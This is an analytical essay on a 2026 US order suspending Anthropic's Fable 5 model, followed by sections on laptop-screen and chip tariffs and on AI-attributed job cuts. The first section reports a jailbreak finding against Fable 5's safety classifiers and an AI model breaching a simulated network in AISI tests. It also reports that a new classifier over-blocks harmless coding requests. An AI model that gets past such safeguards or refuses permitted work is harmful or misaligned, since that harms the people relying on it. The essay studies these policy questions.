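Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, calls the order a misunderstanding. It says Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. A company source told Axios only that officials had known about it and not objected.

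Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence from the government and had to work out which report had prompted the order. It judged Amazon's finding to be narrow and argued that if the government recalled a model over every finding like this one, no company could release a new frontier model. But Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it acts under a law with a fair and transparent process.

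Neither side disputes that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that the company kept the model running until the letter came. They disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials describe hours of talks on Friday before they resorted to the order, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Both accounts could be partly right if the earlier talks were about a software fault and the word "threat" came up only at 1 p.m.

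Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. All eight models it tried on the most serious task, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do it. Anthropic was a party to the dispute and had a great deal to lose, including sales of its best model just after it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat.

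Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report. She was in the US delegation that won exemptions for security researchers from the Wassenaar export controls. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic had picked her and given her the report, so she was not neutral. But she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and thezvi, who followed the dispute closely, had seen nobody claim that she had misread the report.

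### The danger with and without safeguards

More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick to lift the order, and the number of signatories soon passed 100. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led the effort, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories, who included people at Nvidia and Adobe, argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that AI had been doing this at superhuman levels since the previous year. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes the letter at length. Most signatories had not seen Amazon's report.

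Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, but argues that safeguards keep these abilities out of Fable 5. Sacks and Anthropic therefore agreed that the underlying model was dangerous, so the open letter's general claim that Mythos-class models are nothing special was weaker than its specific claim about Amazon's finding.

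Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, also suggest that such models are dangerous without safeguards. The institute lets models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first to beat its small, weakly defended network, though most of the model's attempts failed.

The attack was easier than a real one because nobody was defending the network. The test also measured what such a model could do, not whether Fable 5's safeguards would have stopped a customer from using it that way. A ban on one company's products might not have gained much time, since Moussouris of Luta Security expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

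According to Anthropic, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and block any that look harmful. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than ever before. A failure to block a forbidden request can therefore happen without giving the user a dangerous answer. Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within this margin.

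The best argument against this is that a technique that defeats the safeguards matters even if its first results were weak, because the next person to use it may ask for something worse. To settle the matter, Thezvi suggests taking a real, unpatched program that Mythos 5 can break into but weaker models cannot, and seeing whether someone using Amazon's technique can get Fable 5 to break into it. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison shows only that weaker models could match what Amazon had already obtained, not whether the technique could obtain more.

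On the public evidence, the order was probably a false alarm about this fault, though officials may have had unpublished evidence. They had a better excuse for it on the Friday evening, when they knew little, than two weeks later, after their own technical staff had examined the report.

### Losses to defenders, customers and allies

The length of the shutdown and the number of people it covered are well documented, but most claims about the harm that followed have little documentation behind them.

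Security teams in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences, and that the order left them less time to prepare before attackers could make full use of such models. This is plausible, but no one has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired or the attacks that succeeded as a result. Defenders could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the signatories of the open letter considered nearly as good as Fable 5. If they were right, Fable 5 posed little extra danger, and losing it did defenders little harm. The loss of Mythos 5 probably mattered more, because according to Anthropic no other model was as good.

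The order also applied to British citizens at the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, according to a post that thezvi quotes, and the administration refused.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts everyone who could have used it. Few companies can have come to depend on it in only three days, and most could go back to the model they had used the week before. Some will have had broken software or missed deadlines. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that their contracts often offered no remedy, because 18 days is longer than an ordinary outage but shorter than the kind of failure that lets a customer cancel. Shutting down a model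 that companies had used for a year would have done much more damage.

The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, including any who might have helped repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that such a ban shuts most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born. This is an overstatement because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

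The largest possible harm is that foreign customers may stop trusting American AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three new models that their makers advertised as safe from American interference. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, and the Japanese company Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

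These reactions show alarm but not yet lost business. Z.ai could not have trained a model overnight, so the order could have changed its advertising but hardly its product. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different companies' models. Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that rise must have come before June, and the Chinese models are also cheap, which could explain some of it.

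A better test would compare how much foreign and American customers spent on American models before and after June. A sharper fall among foreign customers would suggest that the order reduced sales. The comparison would need to cover more than the first few months, because foreign manufacturers took years to design out American parts in response to the satellite rules. AI customers can switch suppliers much faster, but they can also switch back.

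### Withdraw first, argue later

Some critics of the order also blamed Anthropic. Thezvi thought the government's reason was nonsense but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway while it made its case. Thezvi argued that refusing the White House was likely to end badly, and that companies should get into the habit of complying first and arguing afterwards, because the government may one day have a good reason to ask for a model's withdrawal. Thezvi made an exception for a case in which officials plainly knew there was no fault and meant only to hurt the company.

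Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, also blamed both sides. He thought Anthropic should have realised that the supposedly voluntary arrangements for releasing models were not voluntary, but he called the order "simply cartoonish". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose writer has supported every serious attempt at reviewable oversight of AI, called the shutdown reckless. The White House had chosen a voluntary system of review only ten days earlier.

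Thezvi's alternative also changes how much harm can be attributed to the order. If Anthropic had voluntarily withdrawn Fable 5 until it had improved the safeguards, the public might have gone without it for about as long. But the organisations using Mythos 5 would have kept it, Anthropic's foreign staff could have gone on working, and allied governments would not have seen Washington cut off their citizens. The order caused those harms even if a pause was right. If Fable 5 should have stayed on sale, the order also caused the full 18 days of lost use.

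### The repair and the lifting

Before the order ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is fair, the government's own experts did not think Fable 5 had been poorly protected before the new classifier.

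According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The company added that it would give officials earlier access to new models and set aside computing power for their research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would take account of how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these.

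These changes addressed the fault Amazon had reported, but not the broader concern. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model jailbreak-proof, and it expects people to find more jailbreaks. Weaker models, including a Chinese one that the United States cannot control, could already do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. Lutnick's stated fear was that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a classifier that blocks one technique does little to prevent that. He attributed the reversal to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), but did not publish the evaluation.

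Officials let Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, return four days before Fable 5 because they could choose who used it. They could have left Mythos 5 with Anthropic's existing partners from the start, or checked the list of partners while the dispute over Fable 5 went on.

The new classifier has a downside that will be hard to trace to the order. Anthropic admits that it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but has not published how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that coding and debugging are the daily work of defending software, and that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos 5. She also thinks that other American companies will make their models overcautious to avoid similar orders. A programmer whose request goes to a weaker model will naturally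 blame Anthropic's filter, much as people in 2015 blamed a browser bug for a weakness that began with an export rule.

Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for this and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary system for reviewing new models.

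## Tariffs on computer parts, from flat screens in 1991 to chips in 2026

Export controls limit what a country's companies may sell abroad, while tariffs tax what they buy from abroad. In 1991 the United States put a duty of about 62 percent on the best Japanese laptop screens, and some computer companies then assembled their laptops in other countries. In January 2026 it put a 25 percent tariff on a few advanced AI chips but exempted those bound for American data centres. The first measure was a response to complaints about cheap foreign competition and the second to worries about depending on foreign factories, so neither was motivated by fear of AI. A chip tariff could prevent a loss of supply, but it would not make AI safer.

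### The screen duty of 1991

Laptops needed flat screens because the tubes in desktop monitors were too heavy and used too much power. American laboratories had invented much of the technology, but RCA and Westinghouse gave it up in the 1970s, and Japanese companies learned to make flat screens in large numbers. The sharpest colour screens were "active-matrix", with a tiny transistor to switch each dot. The fullest account of the dispute is the Office of Technology Assessment's *Strategies and Policies for the Domestic Flat Panel Display Industry* (1995), written for Congress. It found no American company making screens in volume for portable computers. The only steady American producer of active-matrix screens, Optical Imaging Systems of Michigan, sold small numbers for aircraft cockpits.

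In July 1990 several small American screen makers accused Japanese companies of dumping, which means selling exports for less than fair value. In such cases the Commerce Department calculates how far the price is below fair value, and the International Trade Commission, an independent agency, decides whether the imports have injured an American industry. If both find against the imports, the government charges a duty equal to the difference.

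The Commerce Department at first treated all high-resolution flat screens as one product, but late in the case it split them into four. It dropped the simpler passive-matrix screens because none of the complainants made them, and plasma screens because they were underpriced by less than half a percent. Those two kinds made up more than three quarters of the imports. That left a 7 percent duty on electroluminescent screens, which made up most of American companies' output, and a 62 percent duty on active-matrix screens, which they hardly produced. The commission found injury in August 1991. Apple, which used active-matrix screens in its PowerBook 170, asked a court to overturn the duty, arguing that the United States had no viable flat-screen industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HIGH TECHNOLOGY*.

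The duty applied to screens but not to finished laptops that contained them. Those paid only the ordinary computer tariff of about 4 percent. A screen could account for half the cost of making a laptop, so suppose that the screen cost $1,000 and everything else another $1,000:

| Cost of one laptop ($) | Assembled in the US | Assembled abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Duty on the screen | 620 | 0 |
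| Other parts and assembly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tariff on the finished laptop | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 2,620 | 2,080 |

The duty turned an $80 cost advantage for assembling in America into a $540 disadvantage. Economists measure this with the effective rate of protection, which is how much a country's tariffs raise or lower what a domestic producer can earn for its own part of the work. The American assembler has to match the foreign laptop's price of $2,080 and pay $1,620 for the screen, which leaves $460 for work that costs $1,000. Its effective rate of protection is minus 54 percent.

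Screens were exempt from the duty if they entered the country as part of a computer, so companies moved laptop assembly abroad. Hosiden, the Japanese firm that supplied Apple, stopped shipping screens to the United States and sent them to Apple's factory in Ireland. The Commerce Department estimated that Apple imported 70,000 laptops from Ireland in the duty's first year. Dolch Computer Systems moved laptop production from California to Germany, and Compaq moved some out of Texas. Toshiba moved assembly of its active-matrix laptops back to Japan, and NEC cancelled plans to assemble laptops in Massachusetts. The trade press immediately blamed the duty, and Tech Monitor mocked the exemption as an "absurd quirk".

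In October 1991, Apple and IBM tried to avoid the duty on screens by asking for foreign trade subzones, sites that customs law treats as outside the country. They would have brought screens into their American factories free of duty and paid 4 percent on the finished laptops, the same rate as foreign rivals. The Commerce Department refused. If it had agreed, hardly anyone would have paid the screen duty, but American assembly would have lost nothing.

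The screen duty did less damage than the list of departures suggests. Passive-matrix and plasma screens, which paid no duty, were in more than 98 percent of laptops in 1991, though the active-matrix share was growing fast. Toshiba and NEC also had another reason to assemble in Japan. In 1987, during a dispute over computer chips, the United States had put a 100 percent duty on Japanese laptops, which encouraged Japanese companies to assemble in America. It lifted that duty in 1991, and some of them would probably have moved assembly back to Japan anyway. IBM closed its assembly plant in North Carolina in 1992, but the screen duty was only one of the pressures on the company. Apple's move to Ireland is the clearest case of harm, because its screen supplier redirected its shipments within weeks.

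The duties brought almost no benefit. No new American producer appeared, and no existing one increased its output much. An active-matrix factory cost at least $400 million, which the complainants could not raise, and a Japanese competitor could undercut any newcomer still learning to make screens without defects. The trade commission confirmed its finding of injury in March 1993 (USITC), but the Commerce Department dropped the last of the duties later that year. Washington was also paying for research, and spent about $646 million on flat screens from 1991 to 1995, most of it through the Defense Department. At the end of that period the country still had no large commercial factory, so the duty did not displace a cheaper policy that was about to succeed.

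### The chip tariff of January 2026

On 14 January 2026 President Trump used Section 232, the 1962 law that allows import taxes on grounds of national security, to put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips. The White House named Nvidia's H200, which it had just agreed to let China buy, and AMD's MI325X. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, explains that the tariff covers only logic chips within set bands of performance and memory bandwidth, so it applies to AI processors but not laptops. The tariff also exempts seven uses: repairs, research, start-ups, the public sector, consumer electronics, civil industry and data centres.

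The exception for data centres matters most because nearly all such chips go there. It applies only to sites above 100 megawatts, which suits the largest companies. As a result, importers paid hardly any of the duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*.

The proclamation called this tariff Phase 1 and told the Commerce Department to report on data centre chips by 1 July. By late August the department had published nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* (2026) relayed a Politico story, based on eight unnamed sources, that officials were planning a second phase that would tax products built with chips. Under that plan, the exceptions might lapse, and each company could import a quota of chips duty-free,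 in proportion to the production it had committed to in the United States. On 2 September Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed that a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In early December it was still only a plan. After a ceremony in Arizona on 4 December, Trump threatened companies that do not build in America with tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry.

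The government could also have taxed the chips under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade official, tax imports from countries whose practices it finds unfair. A 10 percent Section 301 tariff on Taiwanese goods took effect on 24 July, and Taiwanese analysts expected it to have little effect on advanced chips, according to TechNews (2026), a technology site in Taipei. On 25 November USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had unfairly built up too much manufacturing capacity, and proposed new tariffs on them. The draft ceilings run up to 35 percent for Vietnam and are 15 percent for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026)).

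The draft leaves out chips, because Section 232 already covers them, and computer equipment, as An Young-guk (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The omission of chips is odd, since USTR complains at length about memory chips in its finding against South Korea. In *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Gundermann (2026) argues that the proposed tariffs would hurt American efforts to reduce the world's excess capacity.

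Chinese chips have their own Section 301 tariffs, including one that stands at zero until June 2027 (Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service reports USTR's reasoning in such cases, which is that Chinese policies undercut American investment and leave the country dependent on China in critical industries. The position in early December was:

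| Tariff | What it covers | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232, first phase | A few advanced AI chips, but not for large US data centres | 25% | In force since January 2026 |
| Section 232, second phase | Possibly servers, laptops and game consoles | Undecided | Not issued |
| Section 301, excess capacity | Many goods from 14 economies, but not chips | Up to 35% | Proposed; hearing requests due by 5 January 2027 |
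| Section 301, Chinese chips, older | Chips from China | 50% | In force |
| Section 301, Chinese chips, newer | Chips from China | 0%, then a rate to be announced | Rises on 23 June 2027 |

### What a tariff on data centres would cost

If the 25 percent tariff had applied to all of the $143.2 billion, importers would have owed $35.8 billion in six months, or about $72 billion a year at the same pace. That is too high as a forecast, because buyers would import less once the machines cost more. The Treasury would receive the money, so it wouldn't be a loss to the country.

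Economists usually estimate the loss from a tax by valuing the purchases it prevents. If imports fall by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in price, and foreign sellers do not cut their prices, a 25 percent tariff would reduce a year's imports from $286 billion to $215 billion and raise $54 billion in duty. The $72 billion of cancelled purchases were worth more to the buyers than the old price but less than the price with the tariff. On average their value was about halfway between the two, or 12.5 percent above the old price, so the country would lose roughly $9 billion a year.

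The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, puts the cost twenty times higher, at about $180 billion a year. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) counts investment that would not take place. A 25 percent tariff on chips and servers raises the cost of a data centre by 15.6 percent, which implies that chips and servers make up about 62 percent of that cost. CCIA calculates that the increase would put $900 billion of planned American investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, an average of $180 billion a year, or 0.56 percent of the country's output.

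This is a poor measure of what Americans would lose. The money and the workers could go to other projects, as with the satellite makers' lost sales, so CCIA's 474,000 threatened jobs do not mean 474,000 people permanently out of work. Much of the money would also have gone abroad. If 62 percent of the $180 billion was for chips and servers, which the United States mostly imports, only about $68 billion a year would have paid for American buildings, power equipment and labour.

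The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. In June CCIA put the cost at $90 billion a year. It doubled the figure in October, mainly because technology companies had raised their spending plans and CCIA had moved its five-year window forward. If companies responded half as strongly to higher prices as CCIA assumes, the figure would halve.

No economist outside the industry seems to have published an estimate. The $9 billion above is a textbook calculation from one import figure, and it values a data centre only at what its owner would pay. If computing power also speeds up research in other companies and universities, or helps the United States stay ahead of China, the loss is larger. Washington restricts chip exports to China because it believes computing power helps the United States stay ahead, so it should count that benefit when it taxes chips at home. A cost in the low tens of billions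 of dollars a year is easier to defend than either estimate.

The mistake of 1991 could also recur. If Phase 1's chip tariff covered chips for data centres but not complete servers, companies would have a reason to import the servers instead of assembling them in America. Extending the tariff to servers, laptops and consoles, as officials were considering, would close that loophole. But an AI data centre sells a computing service, and an American company can install its chips in Canada or Norway, run its models there and send the answers home duty-free. CCIA points out that buyers already want more chips than manufacturers can make. In such a shortage, a tariff would affect where chips are installed more than how many are sold. Electricity, building permits and data laws would keep many projects in the United States, but a data centre that does go abroad will stay there after the tariff ends.

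For now, the harm is mostly uncertainty. Stan notes that every operator planning an American data centre has to assume the exemption will last. Companies order chips and power connections years ahead, so even a tariff that never takes effect can affect where they build.

### The case for taxing chips

The best argument for a chip tariff is that buyers don't take American dependence on Taiwan into account when they choose chips. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. Each American company sensibly buys the best chip at the lowest price, since its own choice makes no difference to the risk. But if a war stopped the shipments, they would all run short at once, along with the armed forces. A tax on imported chips makes buyers take some account of this risk and gives manufacturers a reason to build elsewhere. Memory production is nearly as concentrated,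 with two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix, selling more than 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main working memory of computers.

The chip tariff has a better chance of producing factories than the 1991 duty on flat screens had. That duty sheltered small American companies that could not afford to build a factory. The plan for the chip tariff's second phase offers relief to foreign manufacturers, which have the money and know-how to make the chips. Trump has also won promises of factories by threat alone, without collecting much duty. If the factories are built, the country will have gained some security at very little cost.

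Companies have promised a great deal. TSMC had pledged $265 billion for Arizona before the December ceremony, according to Inquisitr's *Trump to join TSMC groundbreaking amid $265 billion US chip pledge* (2026). Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, gives a "potential" total of $365 billion after it, which may count the same $100 billion twice. Construction is a better guide:

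| Project | Size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | $265 billion or more | Work starting on the fifth phase |
| Solidigm, New York, two memory factories | About $45 billion | Cancelled |
| SK hynix, Indiana, memory packaging | $4 billion | Work began in August; output due in late 2029 |

TSMC began building in Arizona in 2021, Congress voted subsidies for chip factories in 2022, and SK hynix announced its Indiana plant in 2024. The tariff threat cannot explain the start of either project, though it may have made TSMC's later phases larger or earlier. Measuring its effect would require knowing what TSMC would have spent in America anyway to be near Nvidia and Apple, and the company has strong reasons to credit the president.

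The New York cancellation shows American export controls working against the tariffs. Solidigm belongs to SK hynix, which wanted to expand its memory factory in Dalian, China, and use the earnings to help pay for the two American factories. The expansion required American chipmaking machines, and Washington has not granted the export licences. Solidigm then dropped the New York plan while USTR and the president were pressing Korean companies to build more in America, as Lee (2026) describes in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*. There may be other good reasons to withhold the licences, but the country lost a factory project more than ten times the size of the Indiana one, which will package memory chips rather than make them.

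The exemptions weaken the incentive to build. While large data centres pay no duty, the biggest buyers of AI chips have no reason to prefer one made in Arizona, so Phase 1 can influence them only as a warning of harsher measures. The proposed quota would go further, but it would count production that a company has only promised. Trump's term ends in January 2029, before the Indiana plant is due to produce anything, so a manufacturer could promise a factory, import duty-free for two years and then back out, citing changed conditions. The government could tie the quota to chips that an American factory has already made, or reclaim the unpaid duty if a company breaks its promise. Requiring finished chips would give a company no relief during the years it takes to build, so reclaiming the duty would be better for companies that intend to build, provided a later administration was willing to collect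 it.

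## Job losses blamed on machines, in the 1930s and today

Tariffs and other economic policies put some people out of work, and so do new machines, so the two causes are easy to confuse when unemployment rises. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and many people blamed machines. Economic historians now mostly blame central banks. AI has revived the argument, because in the first eight months of 2026 American employers cited it for more job cuts than any other reason.

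### The machine theory of the Depression

British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He meant that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He expected this to pass, and thought that within a century people might work 15 hours a week. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* describes Keynes as noting that such fears had been wrong every time, but he thought the problem was real and that his readers would hear much more of it. He blamed the slump on falling investment and interest rates that were too high, not on technological unemployment.

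Technocracy, a movement led by Howard Scott, who presented himself as an engineer, brought the idea to a mass audience in the United States. Scott's group worked at Columbia University on a survey of energy and employment in American industry. It argued that machines made so much with so little labour that wages could never again buy everything produced, and that engineers should replace money with certificates based on energy. Newspapers covered Technocracy heavily in the winter of 1932–33, until reporters questioned Scott's credentials and figures and Columbia ended the arrangement.

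Officials also took the theory seriously. The Roosevelt administration's 1933 code for cotton textiles limited mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week, partly to spread the work and partly to hold up prices. In 1935 the Works Progress Administration, the government's job-creation agency, set up a large research project on how new industrial techniques affected re-employment. As late as January 1940, President Roosevelt told Congress that the country had not found a way to employ the surplus labour its industrial efficiency had created.

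### Money, gold and the Smoot-Hawley tariff

American factories adopted labour-saving machines throughout the 1920s while unemployment mostly stayed low, so machines cannot easily explain its rise from about 3 percent in 1929 to 25 percent in 1933. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), pointed to the money supply, which fell by more than a third over the same years. As banks failed, depositors took out cash and the surviving banks lent less, so people had less money to spend. Prices fell by about a quarter, debts became harder to repay, and companies that could not cover their costs dismissed workers. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could have lent freely to banks and bought government bonds on a large scale, but it let thousands of banks fail and, in October 1931, raised its lending rate from 1.5 to 3.5 percent.

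It raised the rate to protect the country's gold. Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price, so a central bank that created money freely risked running out of gold. In *Golden Fetters* (1992), Barry Eichengreen argues that this promise spread the slump from country to country and stopped governments from ending it. Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs had earlier compared ten European countries that had access to much the same machines. They found that countries that left gold early, such as Britain in 1931, had recovered much further by 1935 than those that stayed on it, such as France.

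The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of June 1930 played a smaller part. Douglas Irwin, a historian of American trade policy, points out that the slump had begun ten months earlier. The act raised the average duty on taxed imports from about 40 to 47 percent, and those imports were worth only about 1.4 percent of American output. Many duties were fixed sums per pound or yard, so falling prices pushed the average rate to 59 percent by 1932. Irwin attributes nearly a quarter of the 40 percent fall in imports to the act and the falling prices together. Some countries retaliated, and Kris Mitchener, Kevin O'Rourke and Kirsten Wandschneider estimate that American exports to them fell by about 30 percent. But exports made up only about 5 percent of American output, and output fell by more than a quarter.

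### The jobs that machines did take

Machines did put some people out of work in these years. Thousands of cinema musicians lost their jobs to sound films, and tractors replaced farm labourers. The best-measured case is the telephone. Between 1920 and 1940, American cities switched one after another to dialled calls, which needed no operator. Operating a switchboard was then one of the most common jobs for young women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities that had switched with those that had not. Ten years later, women who were operators at the time of the switch were less likely to be working, and those who did work often earned less. The young women who came after them were as likely as before to find a job, often as secretaries or in restaurants.

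New technology may also have slowed the recovery. The economic historian Alexander Field calculated that American productivity grew unusually fast in the 1930s. By 1937 output had passed its 1929 level, but between 9 and 14 percent of workers were still unemployed, depending on whether the count includes people on government work schemes. Higher productivity helps explain this, because the same output needed fewer hours of work. War orders then brought unemployment close to zero within a few years, even though factories kept their machines. Displaced workers could find other work once people were spending enough, which they had not been in the 1930s.

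### The reasons employers give

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by stated reason. The 2025 figures below come from its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) and the 2026 figures from its *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). For 2025, the federal row shows the cuts linked to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and for 2026 it combines two smaller categories.

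| Stated reason | Job cuts, 2025 | Job cuts, January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 54,836 | 116,175 |
| Market and economic conditions | 253,206 | 105,335 |
| Closings | 191,480 | 91,373 |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 73,649 |
| Federal cutbacks | 293,753 | 3,227 |
| Tariffs | 7,908 | 331 |
| All reasons, including others | 1,206,374 | 529,914 |

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, attributing 25,107 to economic conditions and 20,992 to AI. That brought the AI total for the year to 142,393, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

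Fortune (2025) described layoff data from Challenger, Gray & Christmas as volatile, and the firm's count of AI cuts is especially volatile. It counted 142 in December 2025. AI's share reached 40 percent of all cuts in May 2026 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2026), and the count fell to 1,265 in October. A single company can change the total. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Challenger counts such plans at the full announced figure, even if they run over several years. Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Many of the AI cuts counted in November may therefore affect jobs that will last for years yet.

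The totals are also small for the US economy. Employers announced 41 percent fewer job cuts from January to November 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The country gained 165,000 jobs in October, more than all the cuts attributed to AI that year, and unemployment was 4.1 percent, according to Blake's *List of companies laying off employees in December* (2026).

### Why a company might name AI

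A company that says it is cutting jobs because sales are falling admits weakness, but one that credits AI can present the same cuts as progress. In the *July 2026 Challenger Report*, Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks job cuts, says that naming AI "can win over investors" but drives employees away. He thinks companies have moved from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. Companies that blame tariffs can also end up in a dispute with the government. In April 2025, after a news report that Amazon might show customers how much tariffs added to its prices, the White House called the idea "a hostile and political act".

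Some of the increase in AI cuts may come from a change in labeling. The firm recorded 20,219 cuts as "Technological Update (possibly AI)" in 2025 but only 12 in the first eight months of 2026. Those 12 were nursing positions that Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated after adopting new software. The firm put them in that category because the nurses' union blamed AI and the hospital called that misleading. Counting all 20,219 as AI cuts would raise the 2025 AI total to about 75,000, still far below the 142,393 for 2026.

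A company can also cut jobs because of AI without using AI to do the work. According to CME Group (2026), Challenger said in the spring that the money for the roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres would be truthful in naming AI as the reason, even if its software could not do their work.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

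The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns jobs that companies never filled. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which handles wages for many American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million workers from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

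From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in other occupations grew by about 10 percent. Relative to where each group started, employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than in the rest, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Companies had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

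Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect AI partly because young workers lost ground in occupations where people use it to do tasks for them, but not where they use it as an aid. But they say they have not estimated what caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and exposed occupations were already diverging from the rest around the time of the pandemic. The gap is also wider in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys.

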